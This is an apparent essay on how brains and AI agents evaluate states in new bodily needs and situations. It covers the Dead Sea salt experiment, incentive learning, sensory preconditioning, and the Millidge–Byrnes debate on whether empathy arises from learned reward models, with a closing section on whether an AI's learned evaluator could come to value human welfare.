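Thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that monitors the blood, also become less active before the body has recovered from dehydration. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) deprived five mice of water overnight and recorded from these neurons with the same optical method. Activity began to fall at the first lick and dropped substantially within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when the activity reached its normal level. Blood samples from other mice showed that neither the concentration nor the volume of the blood had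 recovered five minutes after they got water. When the researchers silenced the neurons with light, thirsty mice stopped drinking altogether.

These neurons didn't respond to the sight of water that the mouse couldn't drink, to signals that had regularly come before water in training, or to several hundred licks at an empty bottle. But a piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth lowered their activity, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst. Strongly salted water lowered their activity as quickly as plain water did, but the drop reversed after about a minute, perhaps because sensors in the gullet or stomach had detected the salt. Eating activated the thirst neurons before the meal had changed the concentration of the blood.

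None of this requires a learned evaluator. An innate circuit could connect cold or liquid in the mouth to the thirst neurons, and another could correct their response once the drink reached the stomach. Such a forecast can evolve whenever the same sensation has reliably come before the same bodily change. The look of a particular gel has no such history, so Betley's result is better evidence that learned information reaches a circuit for bodily needs.

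### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Laboratory mice have been hungry before and may have learned what food does for them. Because laboratory rats normally get plenty of salt, Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, could test how rats respond to a familiar cue when they need salt for the first time.

Twelve rats each had a tube that delivered liquid into the mouth. From time to time, a metal lever slid out of the wall while a sound played, and the rat then received a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The rats gaped in disgust. The lever was only a signal, since pressing it had no effect on the squirt. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a pleasant sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing.

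After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of sodium deficiency and produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. The percentage is so large partly because they had avoided the lever before, but the reversal is clear even without that figure. Every rat stayed within 8 centimetres of the lever after its first appearance.

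The rats didn't become more interested in the sugar lever, and they still almost never approached the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Towards the end of the salt lever's presentations, over 80% of the rats also made the mouth and paw movements that rats make when they enjoy a taste, before they had tasted any salt in the new state.

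Later that day, the experimenters delivered the salt again. The rats now made about forty times as many pleasure reactions to it as on any earlier day, but tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Over the following days, the rats had free access to weaker salt water and their sodium levels recovered. When they saw the lever again, its value had partly returned to negative. They had not tasted the 9% solution since the day they enjoyed it, so no new unpleasant experience could explain the reversal.

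Simple temporal-difference learning wrongly predicts the result of the first test. Suppose training has given the lever a value of −1, and the salt is now worth +1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, one taste would raise the lever's value to 0, and a second to 0.5. A rat that relied on this stored value would need two tastes before it found the lever attractive, but the real rats were attracted to it without tasting the salt again.

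In another 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that indicates recent activity in neurons, under four conditions. The salt lever and the salt appetite together raised Fos by as much as 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens and by over 450% in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. The appetite alone produced smaller increases in fewer areas. These measurements show where activity changed, but not which changes made the lever attractive.

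In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes points out that earlier in their lives the rats may sometimes have eaten slightly salty food when they were slightly short of salt. Their value function could then have learned that salt is good in that state, and generalised to the strong solution. Byrnes doesn't favour this explanation but thinks it is worth checking. Until someone checks it, it is likely but not certain that the rats used innate knowledge.

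### Rats that had to taste first

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found rats much less adaptable in experiments on incentive learning, which means learning through experience what an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state. As Byrnes describes the experiments, hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty, disconnected both devices, and counted how often the rats tried each one. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets do not.

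Other rats first received sugar water and pellets without having to do anything for them. Some had these sessions while hungry, and later behaved like the first rats. Others had them while thirsty, and in the final test they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had learned what sugar water was like when thirsty before they learned how to get it, and they could combine the two pieces of knowledge.

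Another laboratory failed to reproduce the result with weaker sugar water. Dickinson and Balleine then tried a weak solution and also found that the rats immediately preferred the right device. They suggested that very dilute sugar water tastes to a rat much like plain water, which every laboratory rat has drunk when thirsty. If so, the rats had done their incentive learning long before the experiment. The same argument makes Byrnes's worry about slightly salty food harder to dismiss.

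Balleine's first study, in 1992, also produced a result it was not designed to test. After pressing a lever for food, a rat had to walk to a food tray and push open a flap. In tests without food, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but opened the flap often. Flap opening therefore changed immediately with the rat's current hunger, while lever pressing still reflected its hunger during training.

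The flap may have smelled of food, but a more systematic study in 1995 found that incentive learning had only a slight effect on actions with almost immediate results and a larger effect on actions whose results came later. A rat may therefore base the first part of a sequence of actions on an old evaluation and the last part on a current one.

### Incentive salience

Berridge's explanation of the salt result rests on incentive salience, the pull that makes an animal approach a cue and work for it. On this theory, the brain does not simply retrieve a cue's learned value. It recalculates the cue's pull at each encounter by combining what the animal has learned with the current state of its body and brain. Robinson and Berridge use a formula that Zhang, Berridge and others published in 2009, which for this case amounts to

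Ṽ(sₜ) = (rₜ + log κ) + γ V(sₜ₊₁)

Here Ṽ(sₜ) is the incentive salience of the cue, and rₜ is the value the animal has learned to associate with it. The last term is the discounted value of what comes later. The factor κ (kappa) represents the animal's present state. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged.

Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and nothing of value follows. If salt appetite raises κ to 55, whose natural logarithm is about 4, the lever's incentive salience becomes −2 + 4 = 2, and the rat approaches. The sign changes because the logarithm of κ is added to the learned value; multiplying −2 by any positive κ would leave it negative.

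The formula fits the reversal, but applying the same κ to every cue would give wrong predictions for the other levers. The third lever's value would rise from the learned 0 to 4, and it would attract the rats more than the salt lever did, but the rats ignored it. So κ has to be large for cues that predict salt and stay near 1 for the rest, and the formula doesn't specify how the brain distinguishes the two kinds of cue.

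Robinson and Berridge describe the missing part in words. They propose that the rat remembers that the lever leads to a salty sensation separately from how unpleasant that sensation was. The present state of its body then gives the remembered sensation a new value. It would have been useful to include a lever that came before bitter quinine, because the rats should have kept avoiding that lever if salt appetite reverses their response only to cues for salt.

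In a 2014 paper, Peter Dayan and Berridge treat this kind of revaluation as model-based Pavlovian learning. Pavlovian learning concerns signals for events that happen whatever the animal does, as the squirts of salt did. In model-free evaluation, the animal retrieves a stored number for the lever, while in model-based evaluation it predicts the specific outcome, strong salt, and works out what that is worth now. κ can act on this predicted outcome, so their account complements the formula more than it competes with it.

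Byrnes objects that "model-based" covers two very different things: the world model in the cortex, which has learned that salt follows the lever, and an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks sodium. The rule makes no predictions, and the animal didn't learn it, so he would not call it a model. The dispute is partly about words, but the distinction is central to how innate and learned evaluation are related.

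### Byrnes's two pathways

Byrnes uses his general account to explain both sets of experiments. A change in bodily need can affect an animal's choices through two pathways.

In one, the learned value function itself gives a different output. Its inputs include signals from the body, such as thirst. A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty learns to give a high value to thirst combined with the thought of sugar water. Later, when the rat is thirsty again and thinks of pressing the lever to get sugar water, both are present, so the plan gets a high value. A rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty hasn't learned this value.

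In the other pathway, the learned functions give the same output as before, but the innate circuits respond to it differently. The salt lever triggers a visceral prediction of whatever reaction goes with a mouthful of salt, perhaps salivating. The innate circuits receive this prediction along with the body's sodium signals, and treat the prediction as bad when sodium is normal and good when it is low. The rat can therefore respond correctly to a need it has never felt, provided that the prediction reaches these circuits.

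A short range for visceral predictions would explain the difference between the experiments. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as it withdrew. In the sugar-water experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the tray and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that a few seconds and a few extra steps are enough to weaken a visceral prediction greatly, while the prediction of general value reaches much further. At the lever, the cortex predicts sugar water, and the innate circuits would reward a thirsty animal for drinking it, but no strong signal connects the two. At the flap, the drink or food is close enough for the visceral prediction to work.

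Dickinson's own experience fits this. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt sick only when he was near enough to see the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His general evaluation of watermelon had sent him out to look for it.

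Byrnes acknowledged in January 2026 that the story also creates a difficulty. After gagging, Dickinson would presumably have felt queasy at the idea of watermelon, so some visceral predictions in humans can reach more than a few seconds ahead. Byrnes suggests that the brain may have several predictors for nausea, some of which respond only to real sensations and can train others that also respond to imagination. He still holds that general value reaches further ahead. His revised account is more plausible but harder to test, because it no longer gives a definite time range for every visceral prediction.

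A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas looks at first like a counterexample. Rats had to press a lever and then walk to a drink, yet they pressed more as soon as they were short of salt, without having tasted it while short of salt. One door led to salt water and another to plain water. For one group, pressing the lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the doors were swapped.

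When the experimenters induced a salt appetite and sealed the doors, both groups pressed equally often. Rats that had tasted more salt water in training pressed more, but whether pressing had ever produced it made no difference. Byrnes thinks the cage and its doors reminded the rats of salt, which excited them, and that they pressed the lever because it was an obvious thing to act on. The result is good evidence that a rat can become more motivated without knowing which action will satisfy the need.

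Robinson and Berridge explain such failures differently. They think a distinctive cue for salt can become attractive at once, but decisions based on the remembered results of actions require tasting the salt again. The flap result seems to count against them because opening a flap is an action, although the flap is also a distinctive object right next to the food and could work as a cue. Byrnes admits that the experiments leave several explanations open even within his own theory. For instance, rats may be able to forecast one of salt and sugar water better than the other, although he believes they still need to taste first when experimenters use salt.

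Byrnes's explanation of the salt experiment depends on a visceral prediction that nobody has yet recorded. The rats had certainly learned to expect something disgusting, because they gaped at the lever before the salt arrived. But an expectation of disgust would be much the same for salt and quinine. The innate circuit needs a signal specific to salt, and he only guesses what that signal is.

### Which knowledge was innate

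The rats in the salt experiment most likely needed both innate and learned knowledge. The rule that strong salt is good when the body lacks sodium was probably innate, because the rats had little or no chance to learn it. They had learned that the lever and sound came before salt. In the sugar-water experiments, the innate circuits could presumably also make sugar water satisfying to a thirsty rat, since drinking it while thirsty was enough to teach this to the value function. Until then, the rat could not use that fact when planning at the lever.

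Many artificial agents would fail the salt test for a similar reason. Dreamer's reward model learns from rewards the agent has already received, and all its past experiences of salt would have been bad. Even if the agent could sense its own sodium level, it would have no reliable basis for scoring salt differently at a level it had never experienced. LeCun's design could pass, because its fixed cost function scores predicted states directly and the agent can change the weight of each drive. The salt rats behaved more like LeCun's agent when the salt was seconds away, while Dickinson and Balleine's rats, which were planning a few steps ahead, behaved more like Dreamer.

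The explanations of the rats' behaviour make different predictions about an experiment that varies the delay and removes the cue. Thirsty rats would learn to push a joystick left for mildly salty water and right for plain water, delivered straight into the mouth. The joystick would always look the same, so only the rat's own action would predict salt. The drink would arrive immediately for half the rats and after ten seconds for the other half. The experimenters would then let the rats drink, induce their first salt appetite, and record which way they pushed when no liquid came.

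| Explanation | Drink arrived at once | Drink arrived after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Only cues gain new value without a new taste | More pushing, but no preference for the left | More pushing, but no preference for the left |
| Visceral predictions fade within seconds | Preference for the left | Little or no preference |
| The rat can work out the new worth of any outcome it predicts | Preference for the left | Preference for the left |

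A lack of preference after the delay could also mean that those rats had never learned which direction produced salt. To check, the experimenters could let the rats taste salty water away from the joystick while they were short of salt, and then test them again. If the rats then pushed left, they had already known how to get salt and had lacked only its new value. Raising the rats from birth on food with a constant, known amount of sodium would make it less likely that they had already learned that value.

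## Generalising to situations that were never rewarded

The rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment had to judge a familiar lever while in an unfamiliar bodily state. More often, an animal's needs are familiar and the situation is new, as when a person walks into a restaurant for the first time or meets an unknown dog. No reward has ever followed that exact situation, so the person has to estimate its value from what they have learned about other situations.

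### Similar states get similar values

In the bakery example, the value function added up the weights of the active features, V(s) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ(s). When a state s produces a prediction error δ, learning changes each weight by α δ xᵢ(s). This also changes the value of any other state s′ that shares features with s:

ΔV(s′) = α δ Σ xᵢ(s) xᵢ(s′)

If each feature is either on or off, the sum is the number of features that are on in both states. When two states share no features, learning about one has no effect on the other's value. When they share nearly all of them, their values change almost equally.

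Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, uses an example about tofu and feta that can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a child often eats cubes of tofu, for a reward of 1. The child's world model represents them with four features: white, soft, cubed and made from soya. These features have always been on together, so they share the credit equally and each ends up with a weight of 0.25. When the child then sees an uncut block of tofu, three of the four features are on, so the block gets a value of 0.75, which is roughly right.

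A bowl of feta is also white, soft and cubed, so it gets 0.75 too. But this child hates feta, and eating it brings a reward of −1. As with the bakery that sold only bread, the disappointment also lowers the value of the familiar food, because the two share features. If the child keeps eating both foods, the weights settle as follows:

| Feature | Weight after tofu only | Weight after many meals of both |
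|---|---|---|
| White | 0.25 | 0 |
| Soft | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cubed | 0.25 | 0 |
| Made from soya | 0.25 | 1 |
| Made from milk | 0 | −1 |

The features that the foods share no longer affect the value, and the uncut block of tofu now has a value of exactly 1. Byrnes points out that the child may not need to taste the feta, because hearing that it is an unrelated food can be enough, and a simple sum of weights doesn't capture this.

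A neural network has thousands of graded features instead of five switches, but small changes in its input usually cause small changes in its output. It will tend to estimate the value of a new state well if the world model places states with different rewards far apart, and badly if it places them close together. A planner that searches for high values can also end up selecting states whose values are mistakenly high, which a later section covers.

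### A sound that never came before food

A situation can also matter because of what the animal has learned to associate with it. Someone attacked by a stranger may later be wary of the attacker's friend, even if the friend was not there and looks nothing like the attacker.

Psychologists study this kind of learning with a procedure called sensory preconditioning. In a typical version, a rat hears sound A followed by sound B, and at other times sound C followed by sound D, all without food. Next, B comes with food and D does not. When the rat then hears A and C alone, it spends more time at the food cup during A than during C, although neither sound has ever come directly before food.

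Similarity between the sounds doesn't explain the difference. *The basolateral amygdala complex and perirhinal cortex represent focal and peripheral states* (2026) describes the version with electric shocks, in which rats come to fear a sound through its link with a light. Rats that experience the sound and the light separately don't develop this fear.

Ordinary TD learning that stores one number for each sound can't explain the result either. When A came before B in the first stage, no reward followed and B had a value of zero, so the error was 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0. A was absent when B later gained value, so A should still have a value of zero at the start of the test.

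One explanation is that the rat infers A's value during the test. Its world model predicts that B and then food will follow A, and the rat responds to the predicted food. Another is that the rat had already learned A's value before the test. While it was learning that B came with food, B may have reminded it of A, so that it associated A with food too. Psychologists call this mediated learning. The rat might also have rehearsed the sequence between sessions, much as Dreamer trains its critic on imagined events.

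### Testing inference with food

Much of the evidence for inference comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, found that this region was critical when value had to be inferred but not when a stored value was enough. Recordings from 21 rats, reported in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, showed that neurons in this region also track the link between two sounds before either has been associated with food.

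Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, tested whether rats need this early activity. They used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex in 21 rats while the rats heard the pairs of sounds. These rats later learned normally that B came with food, but they went to the food cup no more during A than during C. The 22 control rats went more during A, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

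Hart and colleagues then made some of the control rats sick by injecting them with lithium chloride straight after they had eaten the food pellets. Others received the same injection a day later, so they had no reason to associate the sickness with the pellets. In the next test, the rats with the aversion responded much less to A. They had not heard A since becoming averse to the pellets, so a stored value for A should have stayed the same. This is good evidence that the rats used the food's current worth. It doesn't rule out mediated learning altogether, because A could have become linked to the pellets themselves during the second stage, and the rats could then have responded according to the pellets' current worth.

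Brain imaging in people makes that possibility less likely. *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* found no sign that the brain reactivated its representation of the first cue in each pair during the second stage. In the final test, orbitofrontal responses to these cues resembled those from the end of the first stage, when people had learned the pairs, more than those from its beginning. *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* found that magnetic stimulation of this network impaired people's choices when they had to imagine an outcome, but not when they could rely on direct experience.

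Going to the food cup shows that a rat expects food, but not that it values the sound. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, removed the food cup and let rats press levers to hear two seconds of a sound. The rats pressed no more for A than for C, although they pressed more for B than for D. For another group, the researchers reversed the first two stages, so that B already predicted food when A came before it. These rats pressed more for A than for C. TD learning explains this result well, because B already had a value to pass back to A.

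Sharpe and colleagues conclude that A had no stored value in the usual procedure. They also suspect that the rat doesn't automatically infer the food's value when it hears A. If they are right, it is misleading to say that A gains value. The rat may predict food when it hears A and go to the cup because it wants the food.

Dopamine recordings are less consistent. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, identified 52 probable dopamine neurons during the final test. On average, these neurons fired more to A than to C, and those that best distinguished A from C also tended to distinguish B from D. The neurons also responded strongly to C, perhaps because C was a sound like B, or because the rats had not heard it for days.

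The later experiments in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* measured dopamine release instead of neuronal firing. In six control rats, cues A and C triggered similar dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, although the rats went to the food cup more during A. When the researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex in eight other rats, the rats no longer favoured A, and A triggered less dopamine release than in the controls. So the orbitofrontal cortex seems to contribute to the dopamine response, but the response doesn't simply measure inferred value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* found that extra bursts of dopamine helped rats learn what a cue predicted but didn't make them work to experience the cue.

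### How fear spreads to a sound

Fear experiments show that animals sometimes store the result in advance. Wong, Westbrook and Holmes (2019), in *'Online' integration of sensory and fear memories*, paired a sound with a light, then the light with a shock. During the second pairing, they inhibited the perirhinal cortex, a region that holds the memory of the first. The rats later feared the light but not the sound. If rats worked out the danger only when they heard the sound in the test, these rats should have feared it, because both memories were intact by then. The fear must normally spread to the sound while the rat is learning to fear the light.

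Wong, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe*, found that this depends on how often the sound and light have occurred together. They gave rats either 8 or 32 pairings and then, while the rats learned about the shock, blocked receptors that the perirhinal cortex needs for learning. Blocking them reduced fear of the sound after 8 pairings but not after 32.

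The researchers suggest that after a few pairings a rat knows that the sound and light go together, but not their order. The light therefore reminds it of the sound, and both become frightening. After many pairings, the rat knows that the light comes second, so the light no longer reminds it of the sound. When the rat later hears the sound, it predicts the light and then the shock. In *Integrating past experiences*, Leir and Gardner (2025) welcome the result as a way to reconcile the two theories, but say that further research must show whether the order of events explains it.

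Hart's and Sharpe's food experiments used 12 pairings, between 8 and 32, so their evidence for inference is compatible with this explanation. Fear and food may also work differently. Fear of the sound was stronger after 32 pairings than after 8, whereas rats in the food version responded less after 48 pairings than after the usual 12.

### Millidge's argument for empathy

In sensory preconditioning, the rat's prediction is reasonable because A did lead to B and B did lead to food. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy begins with a mistaken prediction, which arises because one's own experiences and other people's are similar. Empathy here means feeling and responding to another's emotions as if they were one's own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

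1. The brain has few primary reward signals but an enormous number of possible latent states, so it has to learn an evaluator that generalises to states it has never experienced.
2. A world model that summarises the world efficiently uses many of the same features for an event whether it happens to oneself or to someone similar.
3. The evaluator generalises smoothly, so similar latent states get similar values.
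4. The evaluator therefore predicts reward or distress when something good or bad happens to someone else, even if the innate circuits respond only to what happens to oneself.

Millidge supports the second premise by arguing that an animal with entirely separate concepts for its own pain and others' pain would need about twice as much storage and twice as much experience to learn them. On this view, one should expect any good world model to have mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Byrnes doubts many claims about mirror neurons, but he agrees that people use some of the same neurons to think about their own happiness and someone else's.

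Empathy requires more than understanding another's mind. AIXI could predict a person's suffering perfectly and still be indifferent to it. Millidge thinks caring comes from the learned evaluator of overall value, while wincing at someone's injury comes from visceral predictions. A predictor that has learned when to expect pain also responds to another's pain because the latent states for the two are similar.

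The theory predicts more empathy for those more like oneself, and people do tend to empathise more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans. The theory also predicts that empathy should be common among mammals. Millidge cites evidence that rats become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat receive shocks, and that they will not pull a lever for food if doing so also shocks another rat.

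These findings fit the theory, but they also fit the more common view that empathy evolved because it helped animals cooperate, since evolution would then also favour caring most about relatives and allies. Millidge's explanation of psychopathy is more distinctive. People with psychopathy often learn poorly from punishment and have an abnormal amygdala, so a general fault in their learned evaluators might explain both this and their lack of empathy. But the two problems could have separate causes.

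### Would learning remove the effect?

Byrnes thinks the mistake would not last. In a comment on Millidge's post, he imagines a brain rewarded only for eating chocolate. At first its evaluator might predict reward when someone else eats chocolate. But no chocolate arrives, so the prediction produces an error, and the evaluator learns to tell the two cases apart.

Byrnes's 2024 essay compares eating tofu with watching a friend, Ahmed, eat it. Someone eating tofu tastes it, needs to chew, and feels full afterwards, while someone watching does none of these things and stays hungry. The world model has to represent these differences to make good predictions, so the evaluator can use them too. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he expects learning to correct this quickly.

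The arithmetic of the tofu example mostly supports Byrnes. Suppose three features are on whenever anyone enjoys tofu, and a fourth identifies the person as either "me" or "Ahmed". My own meals have a reward of 1 and Ahmed's a reward of 0. After many meals of both kinds, each shared feature has a weight of 1/7, "me" has 4/7 and "Ahmed" has −3/7. Ahmed's enjoyment then has a value of 3/7 − 3/7 = 0, as Byrnes predicts. But a stranger's enjoyment still has a value of 3/7, because nothing has corrected it yet. If the world model has a feature for "someone else" instead of one for Ahmed, the correction applies to strangers as well. An adult has watched thousands of people eat and certainly has such a concept, so little of the value given to a stranger's enjoyment should remain.

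Some visceral predictions may be harder to correct. When a commenter asked about people tensing their stomachs when they see someone punched, Byrnes replied that such a false alarm does little harm. If a movement at the edge of one's vision has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, tensing every time means 49 needless reactions for each useful one, which is worthwhile if the blow is serious enough. The brain may therefore learn only slowly from these false alarms. He also guesses that the brain uses far more neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad than to decide when to tense the stomach, so it can make finer distinctions about value. Wincing could therefore persist in situations where a desire to help would not.

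Another possibility is that the predictions are true. One commenter suggested that in a very social species, and especially for the young, others' well-being predicts one's own. Michon, Packheiser and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents*, likewise argue that rodents may gain selfish benefits from approaching companions in a positive state. Byrnes doubts that this could explain lasting concern. He argues that if people were kind only because it benefited them, they would stop once it no longer did, as readily as he started driving once he was old enough to be allowed.

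Millidge accepts part of the objection. People do become less sensitive to others' joy and pain after seeing a lot of it, and Millidge thinks this kind of correction happens often. Where empathy persists, other mechanisms must be using the signal before learning removes it. For example, the brain might send the prediction error through a region that detects whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and then produce a positive or negative reward. Millidge thinks evolution and learning can build more complex social emotions from the original effect.

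In a brain-recording study that Millidge describes, Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian-Arab adolescents at first responded empathically to people from both groups. Their response to the other group then weakened, while their response to their own group grew. This is consistent with the early response coming from a learned evaluator's mistake, but an innate reaction to signs of distress could produce the same pattern.

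Byrnes found the reply too vague and asked how the extra region would recognise a friend. He prefers a broadly similar theory, in which the brain can detect when a thought is a simulation of someone else's feelings, and can then withhold the error signal or use the information in some other way. The two largely agree that shared features exist and that some further mechanism is needed for them to produce empathy. Byrnes has the stronger case when he argues that empathy does not arise by default, because a mechanism that protects the prediction from correction is an addition to the ordinary learning process.

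### Envy and pleasure at a rival's misfortune

People don't always share the feelings they imagine in others. *Children's Reasoning About Empathy and Social Relationships* (Smith-Flores, Bonamy and Powell, 2023) uses the term counter-empathy for sadness at someone's good fortune and for happiness at their bad fortune, which is often called schadenfreude.

Generalisation by similarity predicts neither. If my own pain has a value of −1, a rival's pain should have a negative value too, perhaps −0.4. Correction would bring it to 0, but would not make it positive unless something good tended to follow. In a contest, something good does follow, because a rival's mistake often means I win. One commenter described chuckling at an opponent's imagined dismay after a sudden comeback in a strategy game, but feeling sorry for opponents who were trying hard and had no chance. Learning could explain the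 chuckle more easily than the pity.

Byrnes gives the example of Alice, who has stolen his kettle. He would be pleased if she burned her fingers on it, even if she were alone and he never saw her again. Her pain brings him no food, comfort or status, so the argument that empathy should disappear implies that this pleasure should disappear too. Empathy and this pleasure therefore both need another source of reward. Millidge's friend-or-enemy signal could provide one and would correctly make an enemy's pain pleasant, but the proposal assumes the part that most needs explaining.

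These reactions depend on how Alice feels. Byrnes says that if he hated swimming and Alice loved it, he would feel no schadenfreude when she went for a swim. An evaluator that applied his own dislike of swimming to her would wrongly produce schadenfreude. To avoid this, it would need an input that represents her feelings separately from the event that caused them. Another commenter thought that such reactions might instead be responses to other people's behaviour, handled by a part of the world model that deals only with others. That would weaken the premise that people represent their own and others' states in the same way.

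### Learning to value a stranger's happiness

The psychologist Yi Zhang led a study of whether people can learn through reward to value another's feelings. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), published in *Psychological Science*, reports four online experiments with 1,500 US adults. Wachtel writes in *How the Brain Learns to Care* that participants watched a cartoon character enjoy everyday pleasures, such as playing with a dog, and suffer mishaps, such as falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show the participant's own gain or loss.

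For some participants, the character's happiness predicted a gain, while for others the reverse was true. The researchers then showed new scenes with the same character and no rewards. Participants for whom happiness had predicted gains reported more empathy and worked harder for rewards while viewing the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and choosing the card the character liked sometimes meant losing points. Those who had learned to link happiness with gains were more likely to choose it anyway, or took longer to decide against it.

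According to *Empathy can be taught through simple reward training* (2025), the character had no voice or facial features, so participants could not simply copy an expression. They had to understand that playing with a dog makes someone happy. The results therefore support the third premise of Millidge's argument, that values attached to a latent state extend to new cases. The latent state in this experiment was an abstract one, someone else's happiness.

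The second premise remains untested, because participants could have learned that "this character is happy" means money without using any of the features that represent their own happiness. The experiments also did not test whether empathy arises by mistake, because the character's happiness really did predict a gain. They come closer to testing the suggestion that people learn to care about others whose welfare affects their own. The reversed condition, in which participants lost out when the character was happy, shows how competition might produce envy. Some of the difference between the groups may come from this condition lowering empathy rather than the other raising it.

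The effect outlasted the rewards, but only within a short online experiment with small stakes. If Byrnes's objection is right, the effect would fade if the character's happiness kept bringing participants no reward. The researchers could test this by showing participants dozens more happy scenes without rewards and asking about their feelings again after a few weeks.

### An AI with a different body

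Millidge hopes that an AI with a learned evaluator might develop some concern for people in the same way. Such an AI would learn a great deal about human experience from human text and environments, so its representations of people might be close to its representation of itself. But its existence would be very different from a person's. It might run in a data centre, have no body to injure, and be able to copy itself.

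For the argument to apply, the AI would need states that matter to its own primary reward, and its world model would have to represent human suffering or happiness as similar to those states. One commenter described this as a common currency. Without it, knowing a lot about people would not be enough. A person who has felt pain can empathise with another's pain, but an AI without human drives may have no comparable state. Suppose designers reward an AI only when its code passes tests. The most similar human experience may be a programmer's when their code passes. Any value that spilled over from the AI's own reward would make it value that programmer's success, but would give it no reason to care whether the programmer was cold or lonely.

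The value would also have to attach to the person's experience. Another commenter warned that if someone likes chocolate, an AI might come to like getting chocolate for itself, which would put it in competition with the person. Further training would also have to leave the spillover in place, but a process that corrects every false prediction of reward would tend to remove it, unless the designers added something like the friend-detecting mechanism in Millidge's reply or rewarded the AI directly for people's welfare.

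Millidge proposes starting with any natural spillover and strengthening it, for example by choosing the evaluator's training data or by editing the latent space to bring human states closer to the AI's own. Designers could then measure the result by recording the evaluator's output for scenes of human pleasure and pain. Millidge doesn't present empathy as a complete solution to making AI safe.

They could also try this first on two simple Dreamer agents that share a simulated world, where each gets reward only from its own food. If the critic's value rises when an agent sees the other eat, the spillover exists, and continued training would show how long it lasts. Even a lasting effect might not influence the agent's choices much. For example, one commenter on Millidge's post likes burgers but avoids thinking about how they are made, expecting that watching it would be upsetting.

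## Whether learned values come loose from innate rewards

Byrnes's argument against lasting empathy assumes that learning removes a value once no reward supports it. If learning always did this, a learned evaluator would depend on the innate circuits for life. But people leave money to strangers, spend years on novels that nobody will read, and refuse food for a political cause, which suggests that some learned goals no longer depend on innate reward. Whether that is true depends partly on what it means for a learned function to replace an innate one.

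### Three meanings of "replace"

Suppose a rat has learned to run to a feeder for sugar, and someone claims that its value function has replaced its innate taste circuits. The claim could mean any of these:

- The value function acts first. The rat runs as soon as it sees the feeder, before it tastes anything.
- The value function acts without further support. The feeder has been empty for weeks, and the rat still runs to it.
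- The value function acts against the innate signal. The feeder now supplies bitter pellets that make the rat gape, and the rat still runs over and eats them.

A researcher can show that a value function acts first just by recording a response before the reward arrives. The mice whose dopamine surged at a sound that preceded food are one of many examples, and few people dispute this claim.

It is harder to prove that a rat will keep acting on a learned value without an innate reward to support it. The experimenter has to stop the reward or make it worthless, then measure how long the behaviour lasts. If it lasts a few days, the rat may not have learned yet that the reward has changed. The experimenter also has to rule out a substitute reward, since the rat might enjoy the run.

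An agent acts against its innate signal only if the signal conflicts with a learned value, the agent follows the learned value, and it isn't doing so to get a larger innate reward. A patient who sits still for the dentist's drill puts up with pain, but mostly to avoid worse pain later.

### Working for a cue after its food has lost its appeal

Rats will press a lever to turn on a light that used to come before food. Psychologists call such a light a conditioned reinforcer. The rats may value the light itself, or they may be hoping for food. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, tried to remove the second motive. As Rigoli describes it, rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. They then received sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick. In the test, pressing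 a lever produced the cue but no sugar. The rats still pressed it, which they should not have done if they wanted the cue only for the sugar.

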